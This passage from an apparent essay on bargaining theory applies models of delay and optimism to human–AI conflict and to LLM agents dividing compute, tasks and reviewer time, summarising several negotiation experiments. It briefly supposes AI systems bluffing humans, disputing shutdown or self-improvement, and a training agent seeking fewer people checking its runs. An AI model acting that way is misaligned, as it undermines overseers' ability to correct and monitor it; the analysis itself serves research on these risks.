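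Each conclusion follows from its premises, so a mediator needs to know which premises fit the case. Fey and Ramsay's conclusion requires a common prior and a settlement that either party can still choose at the last moment. Many disputes lack such a settlement. For example, a plaintiff can insist on a trial whatever the defendant wants. Slantchev and Tarar's conclusion is compatible with a common prior, but it requires a party that can fight alone or an offer that the proposer can't revise. Smith and Stam's conclusion, like those of Yildiz and Ali, requires disagreements that survive an open exchange of views.

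The Texas experiment somewhat supports that last premise, since people with the same evidence made different forecasts. Fearon would call this bounded rationality, and he finds it entirely plausible that real leaders disagree for such reasons. For choosing a remedy, the label matters less than whether sharing evidence closes the gap between the parties' forecasts.

### Whether capable AI systems would disagree about power

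Goldstein applies these ideas to a possible conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. There would be no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, the weapons might be largely digital, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations.

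These are mostly reasons for uncertainty rather than disagreement. Goldstein recognises this and gives three further reasons why the two sides might disagree. Humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently. Humans may be overconfident, especially if they refuse to believe that an AI system could be an independent agent. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing could be more effective when AI capabilities are hard to measure. In bargaining theory, differences in analysing evidence can act like differing priors, while bluffing requires private information.

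AI systems might also have less to disagree about, because one system could let another inspect its code or question a copy of it, and so prove things that a government could only assert. But a developer racing to build powerful AI may find the technology needed for this too risky to adopt, and some facts about a complex system may be too hard to verify even with full access. Disclosure can also weaken the party that discloses, as it would have weakened Japan in 1904. Even with disclosure and reliable promises, two systems could still misjudge each other's strategies or pursue conflict for its own sake.

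Shared information wouldn't necessarily produce shared beliefs either. Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, and systems from different developers may not have one. Even copies of the same model overrated their own chances in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, so identical training doesn't guarantee agreement between copies on opposite sides.

Binding commitments could cause a stand-off between AI agents even if they hide nothing from each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who can each commit to a program that decides what they will demand. A program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. In the model, there is no private information and all commitments are fully credible, so broken promises are not a problem.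 Alice may still lock in a demand for 50% while Bob locks in 70%, because each has to choose before knowing for certain what the other has chosen.

Goldstein treats shifting power as a separate danger. AI systems tend to become more capable over time, sometimes suddenly, so humans might not trust a deal with a system that could soon demand better terms. Some disputes would also be about power itself, such as whether an AI system may improve itself or whether humans can switch it off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes to countries competing to develop superintelligent AI, and argues that commitment problems are the greater risk. A country that expects a rival to develop it first may want to attack before that happens, even if both agree about who is ahead.

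### Two experiments with language models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models bargain when one of them has private information. A seller and a buyer negotiated how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller knew the two were equally likely. Both knew the costs, the retail price and how much each would lose by waiting, and they took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. In the main part of the experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

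| | Language models | Theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Rounds when the buyer opened | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| Rounds when the seller opened | 2.99 | 1.50 |
| Share of the possible surplus kept after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models almost always agreed, but they lost a third of the surplus, mostly by taking too long. In theory, hidden information should cause a delay only when the seller opens, because the seller may have to make an offer that a low-demand buyer will refuse. The models took about three rounds regardless of who opened, so a rational response to hidden information can't explain most of the delay. Liang and Xu attribute it to rules of thumb. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between high and low demand, instead of making an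 offer designed to reveal the buyer's demand. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but found more valuable deals.

Buyers with high demand bluffed by pretending to have low demand in 13.8% of their turns on average, while buyers with low demand hardly ever used such tactics. But the models bluffed least when the buyer was impatient, which is when the theory predicts the most bluffing. Differing beliefs about power are an unlikely cause of the delay, since the models had information about the order of offers and how patient each side was. However, Liang and Xu didn't ask the models to state their expected shares. The seller didn't know the buyer's demand in any variation of the experiment. Running the same negotiations with a seller who does know it would show how much of the delay this secrecy causes.

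Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models play a simple game of war and peace. In each period every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anybody attacks. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing. It likes peace second best, then a war in which everyone attacks, and it does worst if it holds back while another attacks. Fearon describes two gunslingers in the same position, who would rather leave each other alone than fight but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, played 80 games of each version between them:

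| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third player makes war more likely partly because there is one more player who might attack. If each model had been as likely to attack as in the two-player games, and the players had decided independently, about 71% of the three-player games would have ended in war. The rest of the increase came mainly from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player games but went to war in 30% of its three-player games. Striking first as a precaution also came up more often in the models' written reasoning, in 34% of entries with three players and 28% with two.

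The game involves no private information and no change in the balance of power, and the players have nothing to divide. In any single period, a player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. Fey and Ramsay use a game with the same structure to show that war can break out between parties who agree about everything. The high war rates are therefore not evidence that the models were optimistic about winning. They fit a commitment problem better, since most wars began in the first period, before the players had any record of each other's behaviour. In one game with messages, GPT-5 proposed that a player give one round's notice before attacking. That rule would remove the advantage of surprise, but nothing in the game could enforce it.

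## Dividing compute, tasks and oversight among AI agents

When several AI agents work on one project, they may have to divide its computing power, its tasks and the time of the people who check their work. The models of delay apply to them as they do to unions or litigants. The example below uses invented numbers.

### Three agents and 10,000 GPU-hours

A developer has set aside 10,000 GPU-hours for a new model (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Three agents want them, one to train the model, one to evaluate what it can do, and one to monitor it for misbehaviour. They can't start until all three accept a division. In each round every agent submits a plan, and a coordinating program picks one plan for a vote. If the vote fails, the hours remain available, but the delay reduces their value by 10%. If the last vote fails, another project takes the hours and the three agents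 get nothing.

Each agent expects the coordinator to pick its plan 60% of the time. The training agent may think that the coordinator favours speed, while the monitoring agent thinks that it favours safety. They know each other's estimates and keep their own. The estimates add up to 1.8, so y is 0.8. With δ = 0.9, δy is 0.72, which is below the threshold of 1, so optimism can delay a deal only if the last round is near. Working backward from that round gives these results:

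| Rounds left after this one | What the three expect from waiting, in today's value | Is a deal possible? | Perceived pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1.800 |
| 1 | 1.620 | No | 1.620 |
| 2 | 1.458 | No | 1.458 |
| 3 | 1.312 | No | 1.312 |
| 4 | 1.181 | No | 1.181 |
| 5 | 1.063 | No | 1.063 |
| 6 | 0.957 | Yes | 1.035 |

Suppose the three agents have six rounds to agree. An equal split in the first round would give each agent 3,333 hours. But each thinks there is a 60% chance that the coordinator will pick it in the last round, which would let it take all 10,000 hours. By then those hours will be worth only as much as 5,905 hours today, so a 60% chance of getting them is worth 3,543 hours. All three agents therefore refuse the equal split and wait for the last round, losing 41% of the value. They could avoid this loss by agreeing earlier on a split that depends on which agent the coordinator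 later picks. If they wait and the coordinator picks an agent other than the monitoring agent, the developer trains or evaluates a model that the monitoring agent has no compute to check.

With seven rounds, waiting for the last round is worth only 3,189 hours to each agent. The first proposer offers each of the other two that amount and keeps 3,623, and all three start work at once.

The settlement date depends only on the sum of the estimates, but the shares depend on the individual estimates. If the training agent expects to be picked 80% of the time, the evaluation agent 55% and the monitoring agent 45%, the sum is still 1.8 and they still need seven rounds to agree at once. The training agent gets at least 4,252 hours, the evaluation agent at least 2,923 and the monitoring agent at least 2,391, and the proposer gets another 434. A developer who builds a monitoring agent to be modest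 about its influence may therefore leave it with less compute if the other agents know this.

### More confidence, and voting by majority

If each agent expects to be picked 90% of the time, y is 1.7 and δy is 1.53, which is above the threshold for unanimity, so extra rounds no longer guarantee an immediate deal. With ten rounds, the agents wait until the last one to agree and lose 61% of the value. With 11, 12 or 13, they agree at once, but with 14 they refuse every deal in the first round and settle in the second, losing 10%. They also lose one round with 16, 18, 20 or 22.

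If two votes out of three are enough, the threshold is 2, and the agents agree at once in any negotiation of seven rounds or more. The next table shows the shortest negotiation, apart from a single round, in which they agree at once, and how they then divide the 10,000 hours:

| Each agent's estimate of its own chance | Votes needed | Rounds | Proposer | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
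| One-third | 3 | 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One-third | 2 | 2 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 | 7 | 3,623 | 3,189 | 3,189 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 5,140 | 4,860 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 11 | 3,724 | 3,138 | 3,138 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 5,217 | 4,783 | 0 |

Under majority rule, one agent gets nothing even when all the agents agree about the odds. If the coordinator picks the proposer fairly and the proposer picks its partner at random, the monitoring agent gets nothing one time in three. If the others know that it expects less than they do, they will tend to include it, because it will accept a small share. They will tend to leave it out if it expects more.

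Real proposers may be less ruthless. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* notes that a proposer who isn't sure which partner is weak may offer a fairly equal split to be safe. But a developer shouldn't rely on this. The 10,000 hours count the same in these calculations whoever gets them, but the people who will use the model may care a great deal whether anything monitors it.

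### When the agents can leave

Suppose instead that each agent can withdraw and expects to find compute elsewhere equal to 40% of the project's hours. Each then needs at least 4,000 hours to stay. Together they need 120% of the total, so the talks break down no matter how many rounds remain, as with the two firms discussing a joint venture.

If the agents are right about their alternatives, they should leave, because together they will have 12,000 hours instead of 10,000. The breakdown is a mistake only if they can't all be right. For example, they may all be counting on the same cloud provider, which has 5,000 hours to spare. If they left, they would then get at most 5,000 hours between them, half of what they could have shared.

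The outcome also depends on which agents can leave. If only the training and evaluation agents have an alternative, their claims total 80% and a deal is possible, but the monitoring agent can get at most 2,000 hours.

### Tasks and reviewers' hours

Agents can divide GPU-hours almost as finely as they like. Suppose instead that the three agents, each again expecting to be picked 60% of the time, have to divide five equally valuable tasks and can't split a task or compensate each other. With seven rounds, each agent would accept no less than 32% of the value. One task is worth only 20%, so each agent needs two, which would take six tasks. The agents therefore can't agree, even though their claims add up to only 96% of the value.

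The agents now need 12 rounds available to agree immediately, and then the proposer takes three tasks and the others take one each. With 11 rounds, they wait until the last round and lose 65%. Longer negotiations can also stall. With 19 rounds, each agent waits for the chance to take three tasks, and they lose 52% before settling in the eighth round. The guarantee that applied to GPU-hours when δy was below 1 no longer holds.

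Indivisible tasks can cause delay even without optimism. Three agents who agree that each has a one-third chance of proposing would also wait for the last of five rounds, losing 34%, because each again needs two tasks. A stall over tasks is therefore weaker evidence of optimism than a stall over hours. If the agents can draw lots for a task at odds they all accept, they can divide it as finely as an hour, which removes this obstacle.

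Reviewers' hours are different because they expire. Suppose human reviewers can spend ten hours a day for six days checking the work of three agents, and any day without an agreed schedule is wasted. On the last day only ten hours remain, and each agent expects to get six of them. So on the day before, the three would accept 18 hours in total, and 20 are available. Working backward in this way shows that a deal is possible on every day, so the agents settle on the first. They are as optimistic as before and have the same six rounds, but too few hours remain at the end to make waiting worthwhile.

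The agents may also disagree about whether to use the reviewers at all. A training agent may want as few people as possible checking its runs, so that the dispute is about how much oversight there should be as well as who gets it. If the coordinator favours agents whose work reviewers have approved, review time also gives an agent more power in later bargaining. An agent may then refuse to settle for a fair share of it, even if all the agents agree about their odds of winning the dispute.

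### Two agents sharing bandwidth and processors

The first experiments on agents that share resources mostly involve two parties. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, simulated a sixth-generation mobile network in which two agents divided 100 MHz of radio bandwidth and 100 GHz of processor capacity. One agent handled ordinary broadband, with a maximum delay of 50 milliseconds, and the other handled urgent traffic, with a maximum delay of 10 milliseconds. The agents held 200 negotiations of up to five rounds. A small language model suggested each counter-offer, and an ordinary control program adjusted it until it was workable.

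The researchers compared agents that planned for the average delay with agents that planned for rare bad cases and kept a safety margin. The agents that used averages broke the 10-millisecond limit 11 times, while the cautious agents never did. The cautious agents saved less energy, mostly 2–15% compared with 26–30% for the others. The study reports that the 99.999th percentile of the urgent traffic's delay was 7.4 milliseconds for the agents that used averages, which is hard to reconcile with 11 breaches of a 10-millisecond limit in 200 trials.

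Safety margins could also make negotiations fail, although Chergui and colleagues counted only service failures. Two agents that each need 45 MHz on average can share 100 MHz, but not if each insists on 55 MHz in case of a surge. A mediator who saw only their demands could mistake this caution for optimism about their bargaining power.

In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) had one agent try to save energy by using less bandwidth while another tried to reduce delays by using more processor speed. The agents had up to eight rounds to agree. As the number of agents rose from two to eight, agreement typically took three to five rounds, and 2.0% of negotiations ended without a deal. But these tests used a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, so the low failure rate isn't evidence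 of how language models bargain.

The study is more useful for its account of how agents form beliefs. The agents look up past negotiations before making an offer, and what they find depends on the search method. In one test, a search by relevance alone returned about ten successes for every failure. The agents shared one memory, so a skewed search would mislead both in the same way. Agents with separate memories and different search methods could form conflicting views of their power from the same history.

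### Bidding for a shared resource

Agents can also divide a resource without negotiating. In a mechanism that Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks, each user submits a bid, pays it, and gets a share of the capacity in proportion to it. If an agent values the whole capacity at V, bids x, and the others bid X in total, its payoff is

Vx/(x + X) − x.

Suppose two agents each value the capacity at 2. If each bids what is best for itself given the other's bid, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and gains 0.5. If each bid 0.1 instead, each would still get half but gain 0.9. They waste money by competing, though neither can do better by cutting its bid alone.

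In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play this game. Agents told to consider only the current round ended up making the wasteful bids. In another version, the researchers set ten rounds, explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and suggested bidding low as a signal and punishing anyone who took advantage. The agents then cut their bids and, over three successive runs, came close to the best joint outcome.

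Since the prompt described the cooperative strategy, the result mainly shows that the agents could follow it. Cooperation failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of the others' actions, although that total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. In a similar game about production levels, agents that valued the good very differently from one another went back to acting selfishly.

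The agents can't stall in Kelly's game, because the mechanism divides the capacity whatever they bid, so a developer who fears delay might prefer it to a negotiation. In the experiment, agents that didn't know how much an opponent valued the resource assumed that the opponent was like them. An agent that did the same in a negotiation might expect an equal split, and a group of such agents would have an optimism of about zero. But Prasad and Nguyen's debates suggest that assuming the opponent is similar may not be enough to prevent optimism.

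### Agreeing easily on a poor deal

Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol give agents a common way to exchange messages and use tools, but don't ensure that the agents negotiate well. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed negotiation rules that could run on top of these protocols and tested them with two small Llama models from Meta.

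Two agents divided 100 units each of resources A and B. The first valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. If each takes the resource it values more, they gain 400 in total. If they split both resources evenly, they gain 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each model under each set of rules:

| Rules | Ended in a deal | Share of the maximum gain, when they agreed |
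|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% and 93% | 75% and 76% |
| Fixed message format | 100% and 100% | 76% and 84% |
| Fixed format, with a program checking each message | 100% and 100% | 78% and 83% |

The 90% figure is slightly too low. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations their program had marked as failures and found that two had ended in a deal. The agents lost much more by dividing the resources badly than by failing to agree, so a developer who tracked only the rate of agreement would miss most of the loss.

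The results were very different when three agents had to divide five indivisible tasks. Each agent knew only its own cost of doing each task, and all three had to approve exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in one of 24 trials. This looks like the difficulty with tasks in the illustration, but Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the weak model caused the failures. They kept no transcripts, so they can't tell which agents refused or why.

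### Three teams, 200 GPUs and private facts

The closest experimental counterpart to the GPU example is one of 158 tasks that Juneja, Albalak and colleagues (2025) built for *MAGPIE* to test whether agents keep secrets. In it, three research teams divide 200 GPUs, of which 100 are in the eastern United States, 85 in the Asia-Pacific region and 15 in Europe. The computer vision team needs at least 60 and the language team at least 75, which leaves up to 65 for the data science team.

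The language team also has facts it isn't supposed to reveal. It will receive another $1 million if its model reaches a target that requires at least 90 GPUs. If it gets at least 85 GPUs, it can extend its deadline for a penalty of 10% of the contract. It has software that raises GPU use by 15%, but only in Europe. The other teams could use these facts to find a division that suits everyone, or to work out how far they can push the language team. In a similar negotiation with the manager who allocates the GPUs, a team's agent admitted that the team could manage with fewer if people worked overtime. This admission gave away much of the team's bargaining power.

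Across all the tasks, groups of two to four agents reached agreement 51% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models, and 29.7% of the outcomes met the requirements. Juneja and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the GPU task. When agents revealed at most 10% of their private facts, they agreed 10.8% of the time. This suggests that secrecy was an obstacle, although longer conversations give agents more chances both to agree and to reveal something.

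A later version of the benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), required all the agents to accept the same proposal. When the prompt left the agents to work out what was private, GPT-4 reached agreement in 13.5% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7.9% and GPT-5 in 5.3%. But GPT-5 scored highest on how well its groups' latest proposals met the requirements, whether or not every agent had accepted those proposals. It seems to have been better at finding good deals than at getting all the agents to accept one.

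These stalls seem to result more from private information than from optimism about power. The researchers gave each agent private facts, penalised it for revealing them, and didn't ask it how strong it thought it was.

### When an authority decides

In many organisations, a manager or regulator decides if the parties can't agree. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, studied this arrangement with a regulator and four interested parties. The parties had 15 turns to negotiate a rule before the regulator settled whatever remained. Two cases were about limits on bank trading. The third was about whose electricity to cut in an emergency, with factories, data centres, utilities and essential services competing for supply.

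Some agents had only their instructions and the last five turns of the conversation. Others could also reason privately before each turn. A third group had no extra reasoning but kept short notes on the concessions each side had made, the state of the talks, their opponents and the open issues. The 495 runs ended as follows:

| Model | Agreements without notes, with or without extra reasoning | Agreements with notes |
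|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 90 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 90 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning mode) | 1 of 45 | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 90 | 25 of 45 |

The authority decided the outcome in 314 of the 315 runs without notes. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on every turn. DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 93% of the electricity runs when they could reason, but at least one party was still rejecting another's main demand on the last turns.

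Holding out could have been sensible if the parties expected the authority to rule in their favour. The contract-zone test would then apply as it does to a trial. But the cases had no numerical payoffs and Andric didn't ask what ruling the parties expected, so we can't calculate y. Other results suggest that optimism about the ruling wasn't the main obstacle. Most groups agreed in the runs with notes, which had the same instructions and deadline. Simple programs that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of one trading case. Programs that never conceded, or conceded only after somebody else had, never reached agreement.

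The agents had to write the notes themselves. When Andric gave Gemini a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained, it made a counter-proposal on every turn and never reached agreement. Writing notes may have helped the agents recognise that a deal was close. It may also have changed what they thought of their opponents, since the notes had to cover this.

The high rate of agreement with notes may not be realistic either. Andric points out that real negotiations over regulations reach full consensus only about a third of the time. The study also counted a run as an agreement if at least two parties kept making concessions towards the end, a weaker requirement than unanimous consent.

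### Knowing whom to trust

A group may also stall because one member wants it to. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026), five agents negotiated over projects with five issues and four options for each. A deal needed four votes within 15 rounds. One agent, the saboteur, secretly wanted no deal. Every game had at least one package that was better for the other four than no deal, and they could pass it without the saboteur. But that required all four to vote yes, so each of them had a veto in practice if the saboteur voted no.

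The same agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. In some versions, each agent rated how far it trusted the others after every game and saw its ratings in the next one. In some of these, it also received instructions on how to use the ratings. The agents included either one or two hard bargainers, which the researchers told to hold out for more than their minimum. The ranges in the table cover three ways of calculating trust:

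| Model and group | Deals without ratings | Deals with ratings only | Deals with ratings and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

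By the fifth game, agents in groups with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur their lowest trust rating at least 82.5% of the time. Ratings alone had no statistically significant effect on how often agents made a deal. With instructions, Grok's groups agreed up to 23 percentage points more often. To check whether the instructions had only improved the ratings, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the ratings it had formed without them. In groups with one hard bargainer, the instructions still raised agreement by an average of 25 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from using the same ratings differently.

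The agents' written reasoning shows two ways in which they missed good deals. Some turned down an acceptable offer because they thought it was too early to settle. Without ratings, in groups with two hard bargainers, those bargainers rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the offers that beat their alternative, and when these groups did agree, it took them more than 12 rounds on average. The researchers had told these agents to hold out, and waiting carried no penalty except the risk of running out of rounds, so optimism may not explain their delay, even though they behaved like optimists waiting for a deadline. Other agents voted no because they expected the deal to fail anyway. One agent wrongly thought a deal was hopeless because it predicted that two others would refuse. One of those two accepted, and the agent's own vote helped to defeat the deal.

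How often agents stall also depends heavily on the model. In the groups with two hard bargainers and no ratings, DeepSeek V4 Flash made a deal in 94.5% of games and GPT-5.4 Mini in 95.5%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 Mini made a deal in 99.5%, but in 67.8% at least one agent accepted less than it would have got without a deal. So a high agreement rate can mean that agents don't protect the interests of the people they represent.

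### An experiment on beliefs about power

None of these studies varies what agents believe about their relative power while keeping their actual power the same. Shah and colleagues came closest. In one of their six house-price negotiation scenarios, both sides had a good alternative and little time pressure, but this increased their actual power as well as their belief in it. Liang and Xu told both sides how patient each was, and Fuad Ali varied the voting rule. Sarker and colleagues did vary beliefs, including by replacing the agents' trust ratings with random ones, but these beliefs were about who was reliable rather than who had more power.

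An experiment on beliefs about power could use the GPU example. Three copies of a model would divide 10,000 points by unanimous vote, with a 10% loss per round and a known number of rounds. A fair lottery would choose every proposer, but the agents wouldn't know this. They would all see the same record of 30 earlier choices, with project details that might seem to explain each one. As in the Texas accident experiment, some agents would learn their role before reading the record and others only afterwards. Those that learned it early would also have to argue that the coordinator tends to favour their role.

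Each agent would then privately forecast its chance of being picked, see the others' forecasts, and forecast again. The second forecasts, made after the agents have had a chance to learn from each other, give y for the group. If the groups that learned their roles early are more optimistic, the researchers will have changed beliefs without changing power or giving any agent private information.

The theory makes a precise prediction for each level of optimism:

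| Optimism of the group | Longest negotiation in which they wait for the last round | Value lost by waiting | With one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | They agree at once |
| 0.2 | 2 rounds | 10% | They agree at once |
| 0.5 | 4 rounds | 27% | They agree at once |
| 0.8 | 6 rounds | 41% | They agree at once |

The researchers would run each group's negotiation at both lengths. Agents that are stubborn or care about fairness might also refuse early offers, but they would have no obvious reason to stop refusing because of one extra round. Groups with zero optimism would show how much delay comes from other causes.

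The agents might fail to follow the theory because they can't reason backward through six rounds. To test this, the researchers could give half the groups a calculator that uses the agents' own forecasts to work out what waiting is worth. If only the groups with a calculator behave as predicted, optimism can delay agreement among agents that plan ahead, but it doesn't explain why agents without a calculator stall. The researchers could then repeat the negotiations under majority rule and record how often the monitoring agent ends up with nothing.

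## Changing the negotiation so that the parties settle

Parties can settle while still disagreeing about their relative power by signing a contingent contract, whose terms depend on an event they will all observe later. A mediator can also try to change what the parties believe, what they know about each other, the rules of the negotiation or the consequences of failing to agree. The right remedy depends on why the parties stalled, and most of these remedies can backfire.

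### Contracts that depend on who turns out to be right

Suppose two AI agents are dividing a surplus of 1 from a joint project. A benchmark will rank them next round, and the winner can then claim the whole surplus. Each gives itself an 80% chance of winning, so y is 0.6. With δ = 0.9, each expects 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, from waiting. Together they would need 1.44 to settle now, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

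They could instead start work today and agree that the winner of the benchmark will get 90% of the surplus and the loser 10%. Each then expects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, and both prefer to sign:

| | Winner gets | Loser gets | What each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the result | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Equal split, signed today | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90/10 contract, signed today | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
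| Winner takes all, signed today | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

Whoever wins, both agents do at least as well under the 90/10 contract as they would by waiting. The winner gets 0.9 either way, and the loser gets the 0.1 that the delay would have destroyed. The same is true for any discount factor δ and any level of optimism if the contract gives the winner δ and the loser 1 − δ. Even a risk-averse agent should prefer such a contract to waiting.

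A contingent contract works only if the agents can start work before the result. If they can't, the surplus will be worth only 0.9 whether or not they sign today, and no contract can give them both more than the 0.72 they each expect from waiting. The contract must also depend on an event that both can verify, such as a published benchmark score, rather than on which of them has the stronger position. Finally, the deal must be enforceable against the loser. Otherwise, if the project still needs the loser's cooperation after the result, the loser can threaten to stop work unless it gets a larger share. Contingent contracts therefore don't help parties who can't trust each other's promises, even though they address differing beliefs.

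The loser gets much less than it would from an equal split, ending up with 0.1 after expecting 0.74. If the loser is responsible for monitoring a new model, the people who depend on the monitoring also lose. A developer could require a minimum share for the loser, but if the minimum is above about 13%, the agents will refuse to sign and will wait for the benchmark instead. Each agent also has a strong reason to cheat on the test under the contract, although even more would be at stake if they waited for the result.

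*Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yıldız, 2002) showed how general this remedy is. In the model, two risk-averse parties own assets with uncertain payoffs. Waiting does not in itself make them worse off, but as news arrives they lose the chance to insure each other against it. If they can share every risk and bet on every event they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, and under fairly mild further conditions it is the only one. Yıldız concludes that the usual explanations of delay through optimism, including his own, depend on an implicit assumption that the parties can't make side bets.

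In one of his examples, each party is certain that tomorrow's news will favour its own asset. If they can only trade shares in the assets for cash, they refuse to trade today and expect utilities of 4 and about 4.24. If they could bet on the news by agreeing that whoever it favours will get both assets, each would expect 4.5.

An offer can also fail because it stays open too long. In another of his examples, an offer stays open until after the news, so the other party waits and accepts only if the news has made the offer profitable for them. The proposer expects this and offers nothing worth having, so they never trade. An agent that proposes a bet on a benchmark should therefore make the offer expire before the result comes out.

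Some litigants already use contingent contracts. In a high–low contract, the two sides go to trial but agree in advance on what the defendant will pay after each verdict. If a plaintiff claiming $100,000 puts the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%, they might agree on $80,000 if the plaintiff wins and $20,000 otherwise. The plaintiff then expects $62,000 instead of $70,000, and the defendant expects to pay $44,000 instead of $40,000, but both face less risk. Yildiz describes work by Prescott, Spier and Yoon showing that such contracts can be the best choice for parties who are both optimistic and risk-averse. The parties still have to pay for the trial, because the payment depends on the verdict. A contingent contract avoids the cost of a dispute only if the event it depends on will happen anyway.

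### Jointly owned AI systems that settle bets

Parties that build an AI system together have to decide how far it will serve each of them. They could have it maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, an approach that a theorem by John Harsanyi supports for people with the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that fixed weights are wasteful when the parties' beliefs differ.

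In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob reverses these probabilities. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gives them equal fixed weights will always halve the cake, which is worth 20 to each. Under any other fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

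Critch proved a general result about Pareto optimal policies, which are those that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. The system must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. As it makes observations, it must also change the parties' weights in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations),

where wⱼ is party j's initial weight and Pⱼ is the probability that party j gave to what the system has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they had to divide a second cake with the same beliefs and it also looked red, her weight would be 81 times his. In the published version, Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling such bets.

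The result matters for stalled negotiations because parties may reject a deal if they have a better alternative. If Alice and Bob each expected 22 from buying a robot of their own, they would reject a shared robot that halves the cake but accept one that bets. Critch worries that if countries can't agree on the policy of a joint AI system, they will build competing systems in an arms race.

The benchmark contract is better than waiting whatever the odds, but a bet of this kind can be a bad deal. Giving all of the cake to one person yields 30 in total, while halving it yields 40, whatever the true chance that the cake looks red. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because at least one of them is wrong.

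Critch also points out that Pareto optimality isn't enough to determine which policy the parties should choose, since a system that serves only one of them can be Pareto optimal. The result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. If Bob has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she would do better to ask for it than to bet against him. The parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their alternatives to gain influence. A party that keeps making poor predictions can lose almost all its influence, even though its interests matter as much as before.

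### Making forecasts more realistic

If the parties disagree because they read the evidence with a bias, a mediator can try to reduce it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried this in *Creating Convergence* with 98 business students and the Texas accident case. After learning their roles and reading the file, half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. They did not show the lists to the other side.

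| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' forecasts | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

On a claim of $100,000, the exercise reduced y from about 0.22 to 0.05. Telling people about the bias had not worked in the team's earlier research. The people told about it expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues suggest that courts could add the exercise to pretrial conferences at little cost. Since nobody else sees the lists, the parties have no strategic reason to leave anything out.

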